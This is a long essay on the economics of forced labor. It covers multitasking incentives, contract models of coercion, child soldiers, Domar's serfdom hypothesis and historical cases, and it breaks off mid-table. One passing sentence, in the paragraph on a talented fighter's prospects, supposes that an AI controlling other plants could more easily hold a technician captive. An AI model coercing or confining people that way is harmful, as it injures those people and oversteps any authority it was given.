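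Suppose an employer can measure the quantity of a worker's output but not its quality. If he pays by quantity, the worker will spend every hour on quantity. The worker will divide his time between the two only if both bring him the same return. Since extra quality earns him nothing, extra quantity must earn him nothing too, so the employer has to pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best linear contract whenever the product is worthless without the unmeasured quality, even if the employer can measure quantity perfectly.

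Their proof requires that the worker do some work for a fixed wage. They assume that people take some pleasure in working up to a certain number of hours, and will divide those hours as the employer asks. Coerced workers may take no pleasure in the work, or only for very few hours. The next table compares a willing worker with an unwilling one, where the value of the work is the hours spent on quantity times the hours spent on quality. The willing worker gives six hours for a fixed wage and the unwilling worker gives none, and each unit of incentive or pressure adds one hour.

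| Worker | Incentive on quantity | Incentive on quality | Hours on quantity | Hours on quality | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, fixed wage | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Willing, paid by quantity | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Willing, paid for both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unwilling, left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unwilling, threatened over quantity | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Unwilling, threatened over both | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

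The middle columns are the same whether the incentive is a bonus or physical punishment. A worker who loses a dollar or receives a lash for each piece he falls short will neglect whatever isn't counted. But an ordinary employer who cannot measure quality can fall back on a fixed wage and still get 9, while a coercer who removes the threat gets nothing. On this reasoning, force works badly for careful work because the coercer has to attach strong penalties to whatever he can observe.

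Goodwill still matters in this explanation, because it accounts for the six hours that the willing worker gives unprompted. If beating a man reduces what he will do unprompted, then part of Fenoaltea's argument still holds, though it applies to resentment more than anxiety.

The women burning the rice field show the same effect in the opposite direction. The driver could easily see unburned patches but could not easily judge how fast anyone ought to move over wet ground, so the women burned thoroughly but got very little done.

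Attention is less interchangeable in practice than in the table. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider work in which doing one part makes the other easier, so an incentive on the visible part helps the hidden one. A technician who reads a gauge every hour because of a threat is at least next to the pump, where he can hear it start to sound wrong. When the two parts compete for his time, an incentive to take readings leaves him less time to listen.

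Employers have other ways to handle work that is hard to measure. One is to give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A coercer could likewise force some people to carry things and pay others to do the work that requires judgment, but the second group would still have to work willingly. Another is to remove the worker's alternatives. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers should restrict private business on company time most tightly where work is hard to measure. Confinement is an extreme version of this restriction. It can keep a man from earning money elsewhere, but he can still sit idle.

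A third option is to measure quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories seldom pay by the piece, and that those that do often check quality carefully. They add that a worker on piece rates may misuse shared machines, since the damage doesn't appear in his count. Firms would therefore have to watch the equipment as well as the product.

### What cheaper measurement would change

If measurement is the obstacle to coercing careful work, cheaper measurement should make coercion possible. The measurement need not be perfect. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) showed that, roughly, an imperfect signal improves a contract whenever it provides information about the worker's behavior that the final result does not.

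Fenoaltea's theory leads to a different forecast, as the invented vineyard shows. The owner cleared 49 with rewards but only 20 with the whip, because he lost 60 to carelessness when he used it. Suppose he can now hire an inspector, at an added cost of 15, who can judge every cut within a day and trace it to the man who made it. If the slaves had been careless only because nobody could catch them, the loss might fall from 60 to 10. The owner would then clear 55 with the whip and should switch to it. But if fear itself caused half of the damage, the inspector could not get the loss below 30. The owner would clear at most 35 with the whip and should keep using rewards.

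Settling this requires evidence from careful work that became easier to check while the task stayed much the same. The checks have to cover the whole task, because people may neglect whatever remains unseen. If a device logs each visit to a pump, technicians will probably visit more often but may listen to the pump less. The check also has to come before the damage is done, and somebody has to know what the right action would have been. That takes an experienced pruner for a vine and a second technician for the cooling system, so good inspection may remain difficult in the jobs where it would matter most.

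When a coercer can inspect work quickly, completely and cheaply, Barzel's reasoning implies that threatened workers will be about as careful as rewarded ones, and Fenoaltea's implies that they will not.

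## The view that workers' alternatives set the limit

Fenoaltea and Barzel look at how much care the work needs or how easily someone can check it. Other economists look at where the worker could go if he refused. A man with nowhere to go will put up with a beating, but a technician whom three other firms would hire will leave, even if his job needs little care and a guard can see all of it.

### Why overseers beat children

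During the industrial revolution, factory employers beat child workers but not adults. Chwe explains the difference with a principal-agent model in which the employer can use pain as well as pay. *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion* (Beber and Blattman 2013) summarizes the argument that a worker with good alternatives runs away from a beating, so his employer has to motivate him with money, while children stayed because their alternatives were poor.

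Applying the numbers from Rasmusen's executive example to a mill hand shows how this works. He makes good cloth nine days in ten if he tries hard, which he does only if a good day leaves him 25 better off than a bad one. An adult who could get 12.5 elsewhere stays only if the mill pays him 25 for a good day and nothing for a bad one, and he would leave if the mill replaced any of that pay with a beating. A child who could get only 2.5 elsewhere will stay even if he gets 15 after a good day and, after a bad one, a beating as bad as losing 10. Both face a gap of 25, so they work equally hard, but the child costs the mill 9 a day less on average.

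The comparison is useful because adults and children worked in the same mills under the same overseers, so differences in how much care the work took or how easily it could be checked do not obviously explain why employers treated them differently. But children differed from adults in more than their alternatives, since they were also less able to hit back, for instance. The beatings were also known before anyone modeled them. Chwe's earlier draft, *Violence in Incentives*, cites existing histories of factory discipline and corporal punishment, so the factories illustrate the argument without really testing it.

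Chwe takes the worker's alternative as given. The employer can offer pain or money, but the worker always ends up with at least what he could get elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this leaves out the main thing coercers do, which is to make the alternative worse. They also note that the link between better alternatives and less pain depends on workers disliking risk in Chwe's model but not in their own.

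### Guns and the cost of refusing

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer has one worker and one project. The project yields *x* units of output, which sell at price *P*, if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. When the employer offers the worker terms, he also chooses an amount *g* of guns, a term that includes guards and seized papers, at a cost of ηχ(*g*). The function χ makes each extra gun cost more than the one before. The general price of coercion is η, which is low where the law returns runaways and high where it prosecutes their captors.

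A worker who refuses gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is his outside option, what he would have if he got away unharmed, and *g* is the harm the employer does him as he leaves. A worker who accepts chooses his effort *a*, which is also the project's chance of success and lowers his payoff by *c*(*a*). The employer sees only whether the project succeeded. He can then pay the worker or hurt him but, as in Rasmusen's example, can't fine him.

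The incentive and participation constraints determine how much the employer pays. The first requires success to be better for the worker than failure by *c*′(*a*), the cost of raising the chance of success a little further. The second requires his average treatment to be worth *ū* − *g* plus *c*(*a*), which makes up for the effort. Success has to be better than this average, because failure is worse and happens with chance 1 − *a*. Pay after success therefore comes to

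*ū* − *g* + *c*(*a*) + (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*).

Failure brings punishment and no pay. The employer pays only when the project succeeds, so his average profit is

*Pxa* − *a*(1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) − *ac*(*a*) − *aū* + *ag* − ηχ(*g*).

The first term is average sales. The next three together are average pay: the part that creates the pay gap between success and failure, the part that compensates for effort, and the part that matches the outside option. The term *ag* is the pay that guns save the employer, and the last term is the cost of the guns.

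Most of the model's results come from the term *ag*. Each extra unit of guns lets the employer cut pay after success by one unit, a saving he collects only when the worker succeeds. Higher effort makes success more likely, so an employer who wants high effort gains more from guns. Guns also make each success cheaper, which leads the employer to want more successes and ask for more effort.

As an example, let *c*(*a*) = −ln(1 − *a*) − *a*, χ(*g*) = *g*²/2 and *Px* = 1.5. The worker's disutility from effort is then about 0.19 when the chance of success is one half and 1.40 when it is nine in ten. Pay after success is −ln(1 − *a*) + *ū* − *g*. The employer gains from buying guns until the last unit costs as much as it saves, at *g* = *a*/η. The best effort for the employer to request satisfies *a*/(1 − *a*) − ln(1 − *a*) = *Px* − *ū* + *g*.

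| | No guns, *ū* = 0 | Guns at η = 1, *ū* = 0 | Guns at η = 1, *ū* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (*a*) | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Guns (*g*) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Pay after success | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Punishment after failure | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Worker's average payoff, after effort | 0 | −0.55 | −0.26 |
| Employer's average profit | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Even without guns, the contract includes a punishment. The worker accepts it because the pay for success makes up for it, much as someone might accept a job with fines. With guns, he will settle for less, so the employer cuts his pay by more than half and quadruples his punishment, and he works harder. The employer gains 0.13 and the worker loses 0.55. The guns' cost of 0.15 accounts for part of the difference.

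Coercion can also push effort above the efficient level. In this example, the value of a little more effort equals the added burden on the worker when *a* is 0.6. If guns were about a third cheaper, the employer would push him past that point. High output on a coercive farm is therefore poor evidence that the arrangement is efficient.

In the last column of the table, the employer uses fewer guns when the worker has a better alternative, though one might expect him to need more. The better alternative raises the pay that every success requires, so the employer settles for less effort and fewer successes. With fewer successes to pay for, he saves less by using guns. The worker gains more than the 0.25 by which his alternative improved, because he also faces less coercion. Scarce labor can raise *P* as well as *ū*, so it could increase or reduce coercion.

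In the example, the drop in guns is small, from 0.55 to 0.51. The effect is larger if coercion has an up-front cost, such as the price of a slave or a bribe to the police. Using guns raises the employer's profit by 0.13 when *ū* is 0, but by only 0.11 when *ū* is 0.25. If the up-front cost is 0.12, he coerces the worker with bad alternatives and leaves the other one free.

A coerced worker also does better under a less productive employer, because an employer with more to gain from success invests more in coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore conclude that a market in slaves makes slaves worse off even if it enslaves nobody new, because it moves them to the owners who can profit most from forcing them to work.

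These results, like Barzel's, depend on effort being hidden from the employer. If he could dictate effort, he would still buy guns, but the amount would no longer depend on *ū* or *P*. The model also assumes that punishment costs the employer nothing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the results still hold with costly punishment if each further unit of pain costs him no more than the one before. That condition may fail for injuries, because a light beating costs an owner little and a severe one may lose him weeks of work.

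### Why a coerced worker might avoid learning

Suppose the worker can learn a skill before the employer decides how many guns to buy. The next table uses the same example, with η = 1, and leaves out the cost of learning.

| Skill | Value of success to the employer (*Px*) | Worker's outside option (*ū*) | Gain to a free worker | Gain to a coerced worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0 | none | none |
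| Useful only to this employer | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
| More useful here than elsewhere | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Equally useful here and elsewhere | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Useful only elsewhere | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

A free worker in this model earns just enough to keep him from leaving, so learning a skill benefits him exactly as much as it improves his alternatives. If a coerced worker becomes more valuable to his employer but no better able to leave, the employer coerces him more. In the second row, his pay after success rises from 0.25 to 0.35, but his punishment after failure rises from 0.99 to 1.30, and learning the skill leaves him worse off. A coerced worker can therefore earn more than his neighbor and still be worse off.

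Proposition 5 of the paper states the general result that coerced workers, compared with free workers, invest too little in *relationship-specific* skills, which raise *Px* by more than *ū*, and too much in skills that raise *ū* by more than *Px*. If the skill in the third row costs 0.23 to learn, a free worker will learn it but a coerced worker won't. By the same reasoning, a coerced worker has a motive to damage his employer's tools, because he faces less force in a less productive workplace. This motive doesn't depend on anger, whereas in Fenoaltea's account the vine-cutter does damage because he is angry.

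Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as another explanation of Fenoaltea's pattern. If the jobs that require care also require skills built up in a particular place, workers coerced into those jobs will have avoided learning the skills. Coercion is then profitable mainly in work that needs little skill. This explanation requires no claim about fear or attention.

The argument does require that "care" mean this kind of skill. Acemoglu and Wolitzky defend the assumption by noting that Fenoaltea himself linked care with skill, for example when discussing galley oarsmen and skilled factory work. But a night nurse watching for changes in a patient's breathing may need attention much more than skills specific to one hospital. She also decides each night how attentive to be, long after her employer has hired his guards. In the model, that choice would be part of *a*, and guns raise *a*. So the argument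 may explain why coerced workers don't become experts, but not why an expert under threat would stop paying attention.

The coercer also has to notice the skill. A man who learned his trade in secret would not face more coercion because of it, though he could not use it openly either. Workers may therefore hide skills as often as they lack them. This fits Olmsted's story of a slave who seemed nearly worthless until his owner's executor offered to sell him his freedom.

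A bigger difficulty is that the coercer can pay for the training himself. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's next proposition covers this case and has the opposite result. An employer who uses force invests more in skills specific to his own business than an employer of free workers would, because he keeps more of the return. They analyze investment by workers and employers separately, so the model doesn't show which effect is larger when the employer pays for training and the worker would rather not learn. A coercer can also avoid the problem by seizing people who learned their trade while free.

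### Sugar islands after slavery

The effect of workers' alternatives is easiest to see where people do the same work under the same laws. Fourteen sugar islands in the British Caribbean came close to this after slavery ended there in 1838, as Dippel, Greif and Trefler describe in VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*. Plantations owned over 95 percent of Barbados, which is flat, while the Crown still owned 70 percent of the land in mountainous St Vincent. The Crown's land was fertile but unsuitable for sugar, so it hardly mattered under slavery.

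After emancipation, workers' alternatives mattered a great deal. Freed people in St Vincent moved inland and farmed for themselves. In Barbados they had only garden plots that belonged to the planters. The planters evicted people who refused plantation work, and constables arrested them for squatting if they stayed. By 1913 the plantation system had collapsed on about half of the islands and was thriving on a few, including Barbados.

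The three economists estimate that halving the plantations' economic power raised agricultural wages by 60 percent, even though the plantations were the main employers of wage labor. They attribute about three-quarters of the effect to a fall in coercion, which they measure by court cases for trespassing and squatting and by rates of imprisonment. Cane was as easy to inspect in St Vincent as in Barbados, and cutting it took no more care, so neither Fenoaltea's theory nor Barzel's predicts the difference between the islands. The difference arose because geography gave some people somewhere else to go. The evidence concerns low-skilled field work, though, and does not show whether bad alternatives would be enough to get careful work out of anyone.

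### Skill in Puerto Rico and Prussia

Two studies examine whether coercion changes what people learn. From 1849 to 1874, Puerto Rico forced unskilled laborers to work for landowners. *Labor coercion and the accumulation of human capital* (Bobonis and Morrow, 2014) compares how literacy in coffee-growing areas responded to the world price of coffee during and after those years. A high coffee price makes unskilled labor more valuable, so in a free market it should raise laborers' wages and give families less reason to keep a child in school.

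That happened after abolition, when price rises of a similar size cut literacy rates by 12 percent, but under forced labor they had no effect. Bobonis and Morrow conclude that the skill premium was larger during the coercive period than afterwards. This is roughly what Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model implies, because a higher price for the coercer's crop doesn't make a coerced worker better off, and literacy was presumably a way out of the class landowners could compel. The study provides little evidence on skills useful only on the coffee estate, which coerced workers would be expected to neglect.

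Prussia abolished serfdom on paper in 1807, but most serfs became free only after agreeing with their lord on a payment for the lifetime of labor they owed him. Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation*, argue that lords who had invested in industry wanted free workers, because only free workers would make the effort to learn and to take care. They measure early industrial capital by the number of water mills per person in 1819, since nobles owned almost all mills, and compare it across 261 counties with how many serfs completed such a settlement between 1821 and 1848.

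Emancipation went faster in counties with more mills. An increase in mills of one standard deviation, a measure of how much counties typically differ, went with an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the emancipation rate. The link held after controlling for towns, railways, uprisings and French occupation. Comparing only counties in the same province shrank it by two-thirds, and what remained could have been due to chance. Ashraf and colleagues reply that mills are a rough measure of industrial capital and that comparing within provinces discards much of the useful variation.

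Better alternatives for serfs could also explain faster emancipation, if places with more mills also had more industry that would hire runaways. Ashraf and colleagues test this by looking at what serfs paid for their freedom. They reason that serfs with better prospects would have offered more, which would have pushed payments up. But payments were lower where there were more mills, including within provinces.

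The test is less decisive than it looks, because a lord whose serfs might leave for a town has a less valuable claim on their labor and might also accept less for it. But moving was very hard, which counts against this reading. Until 1842, a Prussian who wanted to settle in another municipality needed a permit and had to pay a fee several times the value of the public services an average household used each year. Many freed serfs kept working for their old lords.

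Workers' alternatives still seem to have mattered. Ashraf and colleagues use the share of people living in towns as a proxy for them. That share accounts for about 10 percent of the variation their analysis explains, and mills account for about 11 percent.

Counties that freed serfs faster also had more skilled manufacturing workers in 1849, as we would expect if serfs had avoided learning trades. But they had higher school enrollment in 1864 and higher literacy in 1871 too. That fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's theory less well, because reading is useful almost anywhere, so a coerced worker should want it more than a free one. Perhaps reading was little help to a serf who couldn't move, while in Puerto Rico it got people out of forced labor.

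None of this shows why force failed in the workshop. Ashraf and colleagues, following Fenoaltea, assume that lords could not punish serfs into careful industrial work, and their measure of effort includes both care and learning skills. Their historical examples are more informative. At ironworks on noble estates in Westphalia, serfs carted wood and ore while experienced, well-paid burners made the charcoal. But the owners paid day laborers to wash and pound ore, which needed little care, although serfs seem to have been available. In the Silesian linen industry, serfs did weave, but for piece wages, with a fee going to the lord. One nineteenth-century economist observed that free weavers made the fine cloth and serfs the cheap cloth. Fear, poor inspection and unwillingness to learn could each explain that difference.

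### Recruits who could not find their way home

Armed groups are an unusual test because some coerce people of every age, which lets researchers compare who stays. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel force led by Joseph Kony, abducted tens of thousands of young people in northern Uganda, mostly adolescents. Beber and Blattman interviewed over a hundred former captives and, with colleagues, surveyed 1,360 young people, about half of whom the rebels had taken. Among young people born in the same year and place, abduction was close to random, so researchers can compare ages without worrying much about who chose to join.

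Beber and Blattman's model extends Chwe's by letting a leader indoctrinate recruits so that they mind the effort less, and mislead them about what awaits them if they leave. In the model, recruiting children never makes sense unless they are easier to indoctrinate or have worse alternatives, because they fight less well. The rebels' behavior suggests that children did fight less well, since boys aged eight and nine waited about ten months for a gun of their own, while men in their mid-twenties waited less than two months.

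Only 5 percent of the rebels' captives reported any material reward, and over half reported a severe beating. Those taken at 11 to 13 stayed about a year on average, compared with four and a half months for those taken at 24 to 26. The older captives were more likely to plan their escape and to know where they were when they ran. The rebels relied more on threats with the captives who were least able to leave. About 79 percent of the older captives heard promises or political appeals, compared with 42 percent of the youngest group, while commanders more often forced children to hurt their own families, which made it harder for them to go home.

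Indoctrination also mattered, and Beber and Blattman think it was especially important. A third of the youngest group said they had at some point felt loyal to the rebels, compared with about a fifth of the oldest. The children's alternatives therefore explain only part of why they stayed.

Blattman put the theory more bluntly on his blog. Able people have good alternatives, know it, and run away if someone coerces them. A leader will therefore pay able recruits unless he can punish people with little consequence, as when the group's supporters don't care about human rights. He may then prefer to coerce less able recruits. Across 40 African rebel groups, Beber and Blattman found that forced recruitment of children was much more common where a foreign government backed the rebels, though they call the data provisional.

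One reader objected that a talented fighter may have no special prospects in civilian life. On this view, skill protects any worker from coercion, not just a rebel soldier, only if someone else would pay for it and he can reach them. A technician who knows one plant's machines better than anyone else may be easier to hold than an ordinary electrician, and an AI that controlled the other plants could hold him even more easily.

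The rebels also made their captives' alternatives look worse by controlling what they heard. In 2000 the Ugandan government offered amnesty to all but the most senior officers. Kony banned his troops from owning radios, and commanders told captives who had heard of the offer that the Ugandan army would kill them if they came out. Ugandan organizations broadcast messages of welcome anyway. According to one rebel commander, by 2004 the leadership had ordered troops to stop abducting people, because each captive would arrive knowing about the amnesty and might set off mass desertion.

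## Does scarce labor lead to coercion?

When a plague kills half the people in a region, or a state conquers empty farmland, landowners run short of workers. The workers they do have should then have better alternatives and be able to ask for better terms. But when sixteenth-century Russia had such a shortage, its peasants ended up as serfs, unable to leave their lords' estates. The economist Evsey Domar attributed this to the shortage itself, arguing in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, final version 1970) that landowners gain most from force when labor is scarce, because free workers then cost the most.

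### Free land and unfree peasants

Domar took his facts from the Russian historian Vasily Kliuchevsky. Moscow fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden for 50 of the 103 years up to 1595, and the Crimean Tatars almost continuously. Taxes could not support the army these wars required, so the government gave its soldiers, called servitors, land instead of pay and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it.

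But the peasants could leave, and many did. Moscow's conquest of the Volga region, which began in 1552, opened up better soil to the east and southeast, and people fled there from high taxes, Tatar raids and Ivan the Terrible's persecutions. Great lords lured others away with privileges and protection that an ordinary servitor couldn't match. The servitors pressed the government to stop peasants from moving, and it did so in stages, until by the middle of the seventeenth century the peasants were serfs.

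To illustrate Domar's explanation, suppose a peasant on free land makes 10 a year and needs 4 to live. A landowner who wants him as a worker or tenant must leave him with 10, because he could make that on his own farm, so the landowner earns nothing. If the government forbids the peasant to leave, the landowner can take up to 6.

As the population grows and good land runs out, each extra worker adds less to the harvest. Landowners who compete for free workers will pay each one about what one more worker adds, which economists call the marginal product of labor.

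| | Free land | Land filling up | Crowded land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output per worker | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| What one more worker adds, and so the free wage | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Owner's rent from each free worker | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Owner's rent from each tied worker | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Gain from tying workers down | 6 | 3 | 0 |

On crowded land the owner earns as much from free workers as from serfs, and he doesn't have to catch runaways. If guarding a serf costs 2 a year, serfdom stops being worthwhile for him even earlier, once the free wage falls below 6. Domar remarked that after a few hundred years of population growth, the Muscovite government could have had a landlord class without serfdom.

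Domar summed up the argument in a rule that a farming society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, so few people there could live on rents. Russia had free land and a landowning class, and its peasants lost their freedom. In western Europe around 1300, lords could let serfdom decline because the population had grown so much that tenants competed for land. The rule holds exactly only if land is uniform and farming takes no capital. Otherwise a few owners with good soil or equipment can hire free workers at a profit, though Domar doubted they could earn enough to support an army.

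Russians seem to have thought about wealth in much the same way. In early nineteenth-century novels, a landowner's standing depends on how many "souls", or registered male peasants, he owns, and the writers seldom mention his acreage. The state replaced its land tax with a tax on households, and later with one on individuals.

### What Domar left to politics

Free land alone does not produce serfdom. The American North had plenty of it, but its government did not bind farmers to the land. Nor does serfdom require free land, since Russia imposed it on parts of Ukraine in the eighteenth century after free land had run out. Domar therefore treated government as a variable his model could not explain. He had found most of the idea in a 1900 book by the Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer, whom he criticized for ignoring governments and treating free land as both necessary and sufficient.

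For the same reason, Domar could not predict what a fall in population would do to peasants. It would raise their earnings if they stayed free, but it would also give landowners more reason to force them into serfdom. He still expected serfdom and free land to occur together more often than not.

He also asked when an owner would free his serfs if free workers produced more. The owner compares the extra output with the extra pay, and frees them only if

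*P*f − *P*s > *W*f − *W*s,

where *P*f and *P*s are what a free worker and a serf produce, and *W*f and *W*s are what each costs to employ. Suppose that the peasant in the example works so badly as a serf that he makes only 7 instead of 10. On free land, freeing him would add 3 in output and 6 in pay, so the owner will keep him as a serf. On crowded land a free worker costs no more than a serf, and any improvement in the work is reason enough to free him.

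Fenoaltea and Barzel disagree, but both give reasons why force gets poor results in careful work. Under this inequality, a coercer may still accept poor results if willing workers are expensive enough. Domar also saw no reason why technical progress should end slavery, because progress can raise free wages as fast as it raises the advantage of free labor. The cotton gin, for example, made American slavery more profitable.

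In Domar's model, free peasants can keep the full 10 because landowners compete for workers. If the landowners agreed not to compete, they might not need force. Conning and Kevane (2005), in *Freedom, Servitude and Voluntary Labor*, model an economy with two landlords and 80 peasant households. When the landlords compete, each earns 19. If they divide the peasants between them and lease land only to those who also agree to work for them, each earns about 33, even though every peasant signs voluntarily.

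But either landlord could do better still by poaching the other's tenants. A law against tenants moving prevents this. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right?*, describe the rulers of serf societies as a kind of referee, allowing lords to commit themselves not to compete for one another's serfs. A landlord may therefore want the state's help in restraining his neighbors as much as in controlling his own peasants.

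Conning and Kevane also formalize Domar's argument in a model where landlords can enslave half the peasants. They assume that a master can force a slave to do manual work but can't make him use his skill as a farmer. Slavery wastes that skill, and with fewer skilled tenants bidding for land, rents fall. In their example, landlords earn more from slaves than from free tenants only when there are more than about 1.25 units of land per unit of labor. The cost of guards, which they leave out, would raise the threshold. Their model partly resembles Fenoaltea's view, because scarce labor makes slavery more attractive to landlords, but they lose the skill that force can't extract.

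### After the Black Death

The plague that reached western Europe in 1347 and 1348 suddenly made labor scarce, and serfdom there then declined. Klein and colleagues summarize the historian Michael Postan's explanation for England. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, population growth had left serfs with nowhere better to go, so lords could demand more labor. After the plague, serfs could find empty farms and jobs in town workshops, so lords had to ease their demands. The economic historians Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas extended this account to the rest of western Europe.

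Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little help here. He suggested that English landowners who had lost most of their peasants would have wanted people to move freely, at least for a time, so that they could attract new tenants, while those who had lost few would have wanted to restrict movement. He also wondered whether owners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but legal wool exports fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400.

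Robert Brenner, another historian, objected to both sides. Labor became scarce across Europe after the plague, yet serfdom declined in some regions and grew harsher in others, especially in the east. He concluded that the outcome depended on struggles between lords and peasants rather than on the number of workers.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's contract model offers a way to reconcile these accounts, because scarce labor has two opposite effects in it. The *labor demand effect* is Domar's. Fewer workers produce less grain, so its price rises, each worker's effort becomes more valuable to the lord, and he spends more on force to extract it. The *outside option effect* is Postan's. Towns and other employers are also short of workers, so a serf who escapes can expect a better life, and coercing him becomes less worthwhile.

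Scarcity increases coercion if it raises the value of the worker's output to the coercer (*Px*) by more than it raises the worker's outside option (*ū*), and reduces coercion otherwise. In the example from the last section, the employer bought 0.55 units of guns when success was worth 1.5 to him and the worker's outside option was worth 0. If a plague raises the value of success to 1.75 and leaves the outside option at 0, he buys 0.59 units. If the plague also raises the outside option to 0.5, he buys 0.51.

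Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this fits the two halves of Europe. Eastern lords sold grain to the west, where demand was high when the eastern population fell, and eastern towns were too few and too weak to take in many runaways. Coercion can also sustain itself in their model, because a worker who escapes may end up working for another coercive employer. The more force other employers use, the less he gains by escaping.

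The model can be made to fit either outcome after the fact, which weakens this explanation. Testing it across countries would require measuring how much each plague changed grain prices and peasants' alternatives in each place, and Klein and colleagues say the necessary records have not survived. Historians can use the model to decide what to look for, which Brenner's list of exceptions doesn't let them do, but the contrast between east and west is not independent evidence for the model.

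### When there are too few people to guard

Acemoglu and Wolitzky add a third effect, which works against Domar's argument. A lord often has to pay for guards, prisons and patrols before he knows how many workers he will have. Suppose 100 lords each spend 1 on guards. If 80 of them find a worker, the guards cost 1.25 per worker, but if only 40 do, they cost 2.5. This *economies of scale effect* makes coercion less attractive when labor is scarce. Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson had argued earlier that Europeans were more likely to set up coercive institutions in densely populated colonies.

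The size of this effect depends on when the coercer has to pay. The effect disappears if he can wait to hire a guard until he has caught someone, but it is strong for a state that must build a frontier police force in advance.

*Slavery and other property rights* (Lagerlöf 2006) bases a theory on the food lost when people become guards, who must eat but no longer farm. When the population is very small, this loss is too great, and rulers do better by sharing the harvest equally. When it is large, wages are low enough that rulers do better by hiring free workers. Slavery therefore benefits rulers only at intermediate population densities, provided that the land is productive enough to feed the guards.

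This fills a gap in Domar's account. Hunter-gatherers had more land per person than anyone else, but they seldom kept slaves. In data that anthropologists compiled on roughly a thousand societies, slavery was most common among advanced horticultural peoples, who farmed without plows but used metal tools. It was less common among hunter-gatherers and among societies that farmed with plows.

Lagerlöf found that extending the model to modern times would lead its rulers to return to slavery, because industrial technology makes workers more productive while population growth slows. To avoid this, he assumed, citing Fenoaltea, that guarding becomes more expensive once production involves many different tasks. Labor scarcity alone can't explain why rich economies, where labor is expensive, rely on free workers. An explanation also has to include the nature of the work, as Lagerlöf's did, or law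 and politics.

### Booms in Britain and a slump in sugar

When the price of what employers sell rises, they want more labor and can become short of workers even if the population has not fallen. Such price rises help separate the effect of labor demand from that of population changes.

In Britain, a worker who broke his contract could go to prison, while an employer who broke one could only be sued. The law dated back to 1351, three years after the Black Death reached England, so England also responded to scarcity with legislation against workers. *How Green Was My Valley?* (Naidu and Yuchtman 2009) describes the system, which Parliament ended in 1875. Their published study compares prosecutions with changes in textile, iron and coal prices. When an industry's prices rose, prosecutions rose in the places that depended on that industry, according to the summary in *Between Free and Forced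 Labor*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which funded Naidu.

This fits the labor demand effect, since employers used the courts most when they most needed workers. After the repeal, wages in counties where prosecutions had been common rose more than elsewhere and followed booms and slumps more closely than before. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues reproduced all of the study's regression tables in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, which confirms the calculations but not the interpretation.

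Naidu and Yuchtman's interpretation is less bleak than Domar's. Suppose a miner could earn 8 in a bad year and 13 in a good one. He might prefer a contract that pays 10 every year, but he will be tempted to leave when a good year comes. An employer who expects this won't offer him the steady wage. The threat of prison made such contracts possible, so the law held workers to terms that many of them may have wanted when they signed. One would expect such a bargain to make wages steadier but lower on average. Holding a miner to his contract when he wanted to leave during a boom was still coercion, but he had agreed to the contract, unlike a peasant who was forced to stay from the start.

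The British West Indies provide a test in the other direction, because the world price of sugar, their main export, collapsed in the nineteenth century. Wages did not fall, although the collapse should have lowered them on islands that grew little else. *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2014) explains that cheap sugar weakened the planters, and that the laws and courts that had kept wages down then became less harsh.

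The islands in the last section, where workers could find land of their own, also bear on politics, the variable that Domar could not explain. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (2020), Dippel and colleagues treat the evictions and arrests there as policies that the planters lobbied for. The planters' political power depended on how much the plantations earned and on how easily smallholders could evade them, so politics was partly a result of economic conditions.

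UCLA Anderson Review reports that by 1913 plantation crops made up only about a quarter of Grenada's exports, and that its wages had risen 38 percent more than those of Barbados over the preceding 76 years. Where planters lost power, wages rose but fewer people held formal jobs in agriculture. If planters had kept wages low only because workers had few other employers, more competition should have raised both wages and employment. The fall in employment suggests that people had been working on the estates because the law had made their alternatives worse.

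Fourteen islands are a small sample, and they differed in more than sugar and terrain. But lower sugar prices reduced coercion in the Caribbean, and higher cloth and coal prices increased it in Britain. The labor demand effect implies both results, which occurred under very different legal systems.

### Three plagues in Estonia

The most direct test of Domar's hypothesis would compare estates that lost workers at random with estates that did not, under the same laws. Plagues in Estonia came close to creating these conditions. *Contagious Coercion* (Raster 2023) studies outbreaks in 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12, the last of which killed about 57 percent of the population. Losses on individual manors ranged from nobody to every serf. Raster found that distance to roads, soil, the number of animals and earlier labor dues did not predict which manors within a county would suffer most.

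The Baltic German landlords kept unusually good records of what they demanded. Contracts called *Wackenbücher* listed each serf household's members, its land and the days it had to work on the lord's fields. Raster divides those days by the household's land, which officials measured in *Haken* of about six hectares. A typical household had half a Haken or less.

| Plague | Manors in the comparison | Average labor dues afterwards (days a week per Haken) | Extra days where the loss of people was one standard deviation larger |
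|---|---|---|---|
| 1605–6 | 99 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
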